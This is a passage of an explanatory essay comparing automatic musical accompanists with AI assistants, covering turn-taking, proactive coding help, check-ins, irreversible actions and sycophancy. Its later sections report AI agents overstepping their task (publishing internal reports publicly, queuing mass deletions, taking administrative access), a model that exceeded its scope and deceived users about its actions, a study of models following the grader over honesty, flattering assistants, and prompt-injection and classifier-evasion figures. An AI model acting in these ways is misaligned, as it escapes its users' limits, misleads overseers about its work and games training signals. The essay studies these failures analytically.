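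| System | Answers when the user has finished | Average delay | Wrongly takes the turn in a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-D2 | 99.2% | 0.52 s | 78.7% |
| BayLing-Duplex | 85.7% | 5.57 s | 27.8% |

The quicker system interrupts in nearly four out of five of the synthetic pauses. If a request contained three such pauses and the errors were independent, the user would finish uninterrupted about 1% of the time, compared with 38% for the slower system. Comparing two systems isn't enough to establish how much slower a system must be to interrupt less often, and BayLing-Duplex may be slow for other reasons. But a designer who looked only at the delay would pick the wrong system for people who pause to think.

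Other systems suggest that the choice can be less stark. *TurnBench* (2026) compares 14 systems on several kinds of conversation. The best one uses voice activity projection, which forecasts who will be speaking in the next moments, much as a tempo model forecasts the next note. It detected 84.5% of the ends of turns, with a median delay of 0.37 seconds, and 94.5% of interruptions, but those took 0.99 seconds. It probably needs the extra time because an interruption can start with much the same sounds as an "mm-hm", which usually means that the person wants the assistant to keep talking.

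An assistant doesn't always need the user's whole sentence to recognise that it should stop. *HiThink Turn* (2026) compares two rules for handling interruptions. The first lets the system act only when it judges that the user's words call for a response. The second also lets it act as soon as it recognises an interruption. The second rule raised the success rate from 89% to 98% and cut the average time to a decision from 3.4 seconds to 1.3. Both rules used the same model and the same predictions, so the whole gain came from acting on predictions the model was already making.

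An assistant that is unsure whether the user has finished speaking can keep quiet and listen, but an unsure accompanist has to keep playing, since a missing chord is as noticeable as a late one. The assistant is in a position closer to the accompanist's when it hears another voice while talking, because it must carry on or stop before it knows whether the user is interrupting, agreeing, or speaking to someone else in the room. A later version of Full-Duplex-Bench tests these cases and records whether the assistant responds to the other voice or resumes what it was saying. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) lists repair after such overlaps among the things an evaluation has to capture.

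### Coding help that nobody asked for

A proactive coding assistant monitors a programmer's work and offers help without being asked, so it has to infer what the programmer is trying to do and whether this is a good moment to interrupt. If it waited for a request, the programmer would have to notice the problem, describe it and supply the context.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) records 398 such offers. Programmers took up 212 (53%), for example by using the suggested code or replying, and ignored or didn't notice 138 (35%). The other 48 (12%) disrupted their work. Taking up an offer doesn't mean it was useful, and many of the messages only acknowledged finished code and asked whether the programmer needed anything else.

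The assistant used simple cues to time its offers. Programmers took up 73% of the offers made after they changed several lines, 69% of those made after they wrote a comment, and 67% of those made when they ran the program. Running the program is a natural break because the programmer has stopped typing to see what happens. Comments were a less reliable cue than the 69% suggests, because people write them for different reasons and the assistant sometimes misread the purpose of a comment or selected text.

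Well-timed offers may also be easier to understand. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days while an assistant in their usual software offered to improve their code. On average, they took 45 seconds to interpret a well-timed suggestion they hadn't asked for and 101 seconds to interpret one they had requested. The researchers attribute the difference to well-timed suggestions fitting better with what the developer was already thinking about. However, people may also ask for help with harder problems, and the comparison leaves out badly timed suggestions.

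*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites evidence that developers often dismiss suggestions without reading them when a coding assistant offers them too aggressively. Most current assistants wait for a fixed time or follow a simple rule, so they treat a programmer who has stopped to think like one who is stuck. The paper's system adjusts the delay before a suggestion, within limits, based on the developer's state and responses to earlier suggestions. This resembles an automatic accompanist that learns a soloist's habits, although a dismissed suggestion doesn't show whether the content or the timing was wrong.

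When a coding assistant's guess is uncertain, it can show the guess without acting on it. The suggestion stays outside the program until the programmer accepts it, so a wrong guess takes some of the programmer's attention but doesn't change the program. An accompanist can't offer a chord for approval first, because the soloist learns which chord it chose only by hearing it, when the audience hears it too.

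## Where does the comparison with general assistants fail?

A coding assistant can show a suggestion before using it, which no accompanist can do. General assistants, AI systems that take open-ended requests in language and may act on the user's behalf, differ from accompanists even more. Some of these differences make a finding from accompaniment useless, and others only change the numbers in it.

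### A specification is not quite a score

An accompaniment program starts with the full score, which the player has agreed to play. It can recover from a wrong note because the next few notes usually fit only one place in that score. Someone who asks an assistant to "sort out my trip to Lisbon" gives it no list of steps to compare with their later behaviour, so score-following methods don't apply.

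One reply is that people can write the score themselves, in the form of a task specification. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes software developers giving an agent a bounded task with a clear goal, constraints and a working definition of finished work. The agent produces evidence, such as passing tests and screenshots, and the developer stays close enough to interrupt. With such a specification, an agent can track which steps it has finished and which remain, much as a score follower keeps its place in the music.

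A specification usually covers less of the result than a score does. The news digest *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. They objected to the code's quality and to breaches of project conventions, neither of which the tests covered. A score also leaves things out, such as how much to slow down before a high note, but the accompanist can fill those gaps by listening to the player during the performance. The coding agents got the maintainers' reactions only after finishing the work.

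Gaps in a score and gaps in a specification also mean different things. A rest in the orchestra's part means the orchestra is silent, but if a specification doesn't mention the customer database, the agent can't conclude that it may delete the database or that it mustn't read it. The agent has to work out what the person would have written if they had thought of the question.

In practice, people and agents often complete the specification as they go. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the agent stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and only 5% of the time to change what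 they were asking for. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic's model Claude classified the reasons. They suggest that instructions are more often incomplete than unstable, and people can fill in what is missing.

A plan that the agent writes and the user corrects may be the closest thing to a score. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they evidently read them. But the rejections also show that the agent's first idea of the task is often unacceptable, a problem that a concerto accompanist never has.

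The reply therefore works for tasks whose result people can largely describe in advance, but it doesn't help much when someone turns to an assistant because they don't yet know what they want.

### Hours without a note

A violinist who plays one note per beat at 100 beats per minute gives the accompanist 100 pieces of timing evidence a minute, while a general assistant may receive one instruction and then work alone.

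In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this horizon doubled every four months in METR's original measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks for METR's November update that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

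A horizon of five hours refers to tasks that would take an expert five hours, and the agent may finish them much faster. Anthropic measured running time directly and found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for a Claude model of that period, so agents could probably already do more independent work than people gave them.

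In 45 minutes, the violinist would have played 4,500 notes, and the experiments on partial correction depend on this steady supply of notes. An accompanist can correct a quarter or half of each asynchrony because the next note will soon show how much is left, and choosing a slightly wrong fraction does little harm. An agent that has misread its instruction gets no such regular evidence of its error, so it builds the rest of the work on the mistake and the error grows.

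Developers can try to restore the missing feedback by making the agent check in with the user. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents that reported only at the end. Seven disliked this arrangement. When something had gone wrong, people usually went through the record from the beginning, found the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. The researchers then built a model that places check-ins to minimise the expected total time.

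A simpler calculation shows the tradeoff. Suppose a task has 30 steps of one minute each, a check takes the user two minutes, and the agent repeats everything since the last check if the user finds an error. With p for the chance of an error at each step and k for the number of steps between checks, the expected time in minutes is

(30/k) · (k + 2) / (1 − p)^k

| Steps between checks | 3% chance of error per step | 0.3% chance of error per step |
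|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 min | 90 min |
| 6 | 48 min | 41 min |
| 10 | 49 min | 37 min |
| 30 (only at the end) | 80 min | 35 min |

Checking the less reliable agent's work every six to ten steps takes far less time than checking after every step or only at the end. A single check at the end is quickest for the more reliable agent, at least if the only consequence of an error is the time needed to repeat the work.

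Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule for checks on 48 people, who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. The schedule cut the average completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. Agents at the time often failed at tasks with many steps, so the best interval between checks is probably longer now.

The calculation assumes that a check always reveals the error, but people don't check that well. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared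 less than real users. Real users approve 97% of permission requests, though this doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most of those commands are probably harmless.

An accompanist gets evidence from notes the violinist was going to play anyway. An assistant's check-in interrupts the user, and people give each one less attention as the number grows. Check-ins restore some of the missing feedback, so they help, but a designer can't approach the accompanist's rate of evidence just by adding more of them.

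Experienced users seem to treat an agent more as a soloist treats an orchestra, letting it play and reacting when something sounds wrong. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. This approach works only while the user is paying attention, and a user who has to watch a long task from start to finish has saved little effort.

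### Actions that outlast the moment

An orchestra can't take back a wrong chord, but the damage is mostly over by the next bar, whereas an assistant's mistaken payment, message or file deletion can have consequences for months.

OpenAI's Dots are agents of this kind. They work through the accounts a user connects and look for useful things to do without being asked. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, December 2026) gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request "once you approve". Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and that a feature called Wallet lets people complete purchases in ChatGPT with their approval.

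The earlier formula for deciding when to report a note still applies. An agent should act without asking only if its probability of being right exceeds A / (A + B), where A is the harm from acting wrongly and B is the harm from waiting when it would have been right. If a mistaken payment is 1,000 times as bad as the delay of asking, the agent has to be more than 99.9% sure. But the accompanist's habit of playing on at the best predicted time doesn't apply, because an assistant can usually wait for an answer with little harm.

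The accompanist's way of preparing applies better to general assistants. An accompaniment program can schedule a chord provisionally and revise its timing until the chord sounds. Dots can prepare work in much the same way. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells workplace software, quotes OpenAI's description of dots working in the background, reading the user's apps with tools that can't change anything. One tester's dot found a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after the tester approved.

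Asking only before irreversible actions also interrupts the user far less than asking before every action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent would ask about eight times in 1,000 typical actions. The estimate relies on Claude's judgement of individual actions. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so some users would get many more requests than others.

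It isn't always obvious which actions will have lasting effects. The technology writer Casey Newton tried Dots at their launch, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Newton's dot declined a request to appear on a radio show because of a scheduling conflict. A polite refusal is easy to send, but the show may then book another guest. The calendar also doesn't show whether Newton would have moved the other appointment.

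A second program could also do the checking. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, passes each action to a classifier that blocks the risky ones. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that the other 11% would have gone through.

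Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Musical accompaniment has no real equivalent, since the sound of the orchestra in the microphone can mislead the program only by accident. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to make 720 prompt injection attacks on each of several agents. None succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.8% did against an OpenAI model with a comparable safeguard. So defences can be very good against known kinds of attack, but an assistant still has to decide whose wishes a sentence expresses before it can follow them.

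### When the error has no unit

Researchers can measure an accompanist's timing error, or asynchrony, in milliseconds. The measure is flawed because a player can hide a bad accompanist's errors by adapting to them, but for much of what assistants do, nobody has even a flawed equivalent. Newsroom America reports that METR found in its November update that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. Reinforcement learning has improved coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, and it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

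This kind of training needs a grader, an automatic process that scores the model's output in place of the people the model should serve. The model may learn to get high scores instead of serving those people. This is hard to detect because a model that aims for high scores behaves the same as one that aims for the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows the grader or the wishes of OpenAI's leadership. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership prefers honesty; in the other's, these preferences are swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a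 supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A model that follows the leadership should keep the promise more often in the first case, while one that follows the grader should break it more often.

The researchers did this with two stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
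|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version looks very honest in the third column, and it would have passed a test that only counted broken promises. But its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, the accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number.

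These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe a finished product, and most of the tests involved coding. The researchers also had to teach the models false beliefs, which may have had other effects. For instance, the documents about honesty seem to have made the models in both versions more honest overall. Still, on the coding tests the models' tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little.

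Designers can tune an accompanist by reducing a measured error until it is small enough, but they can't tune a general assistant this way. They can measure only a stand-in for the assistant's error, and the assistant can learn to score well on it without becoming more helpful. A mild form of this problem has already occurred in music, where some improvising programs earned high harmony scores by repeating a few safe chords.

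The method of testing does still apply to general assistants. Wu and colleagues gave their accompaniment models an unrelated piece as input and could tell, without judging the music, that some did not respond to the other players. Højmark and colleagues, working with language models, also changed one thing and observed whether the behaviour changed with it. Neither test needs a measure of how well the system served anyone. The test on language models is much harder to run, though, because it requires retraining the model, which an ordinary user can't do.

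### More than it was asked to do

An automatic accompanist can only play its part early, late, loudly or softly, or lose its place. Even when the tempo ran away at the opening of its duet, the ACCompanion played the right notes at the wrong speed. An agent with a browser and a user's passwords isn't limited to a short list of actions, so it can override the user by doing things that were never part of the task.

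In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was willing to go beyond what it was originally asked to do without checking back for directions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave this explanation and said the model also showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

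Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the new model to be a major improvement at handling tasks without human help. One model is not enough evidence that this ability and such misconduct go together. But persistence could plausibly produce both, since an agent that keeps looking for a way around obstacles will sometimes find one that the user would have forbidden.

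The failure to report actions may matter more for the comparison than the excess. A soloist hears every note the orchestra plays, but a user learns much of what an agent did from the agent's own account. Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.1 Astra regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Check-ins with such an agent help little, because the user is checking a false record. OpenAI found the problem before release and chose the earlier, better-behaved GPT-6 Astra to run Dots.

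Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which auto mode stopped an agent from exceeding its task:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes in about 2,000 places at once, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.
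- An agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control.

In at least the first and third cases, the person's goal was fairly clear, and the agent inferred it but chose an unacceptable way to achieve it. Score following doesn't help with choosing an acceptable way, because the score specifies how to reach the goal as well as the goal itself.

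Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, perhaps partly by how risky the work was, so the mode may not explain the whole difference. The sample also can't show how common such actions are in ordinary use.

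Some of the accompanist's safety carries over to general assistants, because it comes from the designer's choice to let the program play one part and do nothing else. An agent that can only read a calendar can't delete appointments, however badly it misjudges its user. But people want a general assistant for tasks that nobody listed beforehand, and every restriction rules out some of those tasks.

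### When agreeing does harm

In a concerto, the orchestra can follow the soloist's wishes without asking whether they are good for the soloist or anyone else. The main exceptions in music are settings like a child's lesson, where the pianist sometimes keeps a steady beat even when the pupil speeds up or slows down. For a general assistant, the exceptions are far more common because people ask about their health, money and quarrels.

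*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on advice about personal conflicts. Participants who used a sycophantic assistant, one that flatters people or agrees with them too readily, were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those who used a less agreeable one. This may be partly because the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic assistant more, rated its answers more highly, and said they were more likely to use it again.

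These experiments measured intentions, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real use, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Such problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

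Some people had the assistant write whole messages to partners or family, then sent them apparently unchanged. A few came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". The assistant had done exactly what they asked, which would have been enough to satisfy a musician using an automatic accompanist.

Users' approval doesn't correct this. Among conversations that people had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. Even a scoring model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the riskier ones higher scores. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since they couldn't observe what people did next. They allow that some people may simply like to defer to an assistant, which in their account isn't necessarily harmful if the person still acts on true beliefs and their own values.

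The rule that the accompanist follows the soloist makes accompaniment a simple case, but it isn't safe as a general rule for assistants. If a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend, the rule takes no account of the friend, who isn't in the conversation. Yamaha's weight γ, which sets how far the machine follows or leads, roughly corresponds to how firmly an assistant should disagree. In both cases someone outside the system has to choose the value, and people disagree about it far more in personal advice than musicians do about a concerto.

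### Learning from choices it suggested

Both automatic accompanists and general assistants influence the behaviour from which they infer a person's wishes. A violinist, for example, may hurry to rejoin an orchestra that has come in early. The two systems differ in how much of the person's behaviour they influence and in how hard it is to correct for that influence.

Suppose a person prefers a formal style for 60% of their emails and a casual one for the rest. An assistant drafts every email formally. The person sends the draft as it is 70% of the time, without thinking about the style, and otherwise chooses the style they prefer. The share of formal emails is then

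0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88

An assistant that learns from sent emails would conclude that the person prefers formality 88% of the time, and would feel no pressure to change its drafts. It could subtract its own influence if it knew how often the person accepts drafts without thinking, just as an accompanist could if it knew how strongly the violinist reacts. But the answer is very sensitive to that number:

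| Assistant's estimate of unthinking acceptance | Inferred preference for formal emails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 70% (correct) | 60% |
| 80% | 40% |

If its estimate is only ten points too high, the assistant gets the preference backwards. A violinist's reaction to a late chord is fairly regular, and tapping experiments can measure it, but how readily someone accepts a draft probably depends on the topic, the time of day and how many drafts they have already seen.

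A general assistant could do something similar to rehearsal by sometimes offering no draft, or two different ones, and learning from what the person does. This would be annoying, but less so than shifting a note in a concert.

In other cases, the user may have no preference until the assistant suggests something. OpenAI says that Dots "find ways to help before you ask". The owner of the television had no preference about a refund until the dot suggested one. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, some people in the study by Sharma and colleagues asked the assistant what to say and used its messages with little or no change. An assistant that learned from those messages would learn mostly about its own style. An improviser who builds on an unexpected chord is in a similar position, but both players hear the result at once and can respond in the next bar.

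### A source of warnings more than of settings

The argument against the comparison is that accompaniment succeeds because of conditions a general assistant lacks. The composer has supplied the plan, convention has settled who decides, the program can do very little harm, and its errors can be measured with a clock. A designer who takes accompaniment as a model will look for a substitute for timing error, and the easiest ones to collect are approval ratings and accepted suggestions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, which is nearly perfect by that standard, but users who had stopped reading the requests could produce the same figure. An assistant could also earn high ratings by agreeing with everyone, whether or not it had inferred their intent correctly.

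However, the conditions that make accompaniment easy also make its failures more informative. The ACCompanion had the score and a cooperative player, and nobody was grading its output. It still treated a silence as playing and slowed down in response to slowing it had caused, and one of its pianists never relaxed while playing with it. These problems came from inferring a person's intentions from behaviour the machine was affecting. Taking away the score and the clock doesn't remove any of them. Some forms of assistance also have timing close to that of accompaniment, including live speech, shared control of a robot, and the 45-second turns typical of coding agents.

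Both arguments can be right, because they concern different findings. The successes of accompaniment depend on its special conditions, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to general assistants. Correcting 25 to 50% of each error, for example, has no meaning when an agent is booking a flight. Most of the failures of accompaniment don't depend on those conditions. An assistant that treats every accepted draft as a preference makes the same mistake as an accompanist that comes in late, makes the player wait, and concludes that the player wanted a slower tempo.
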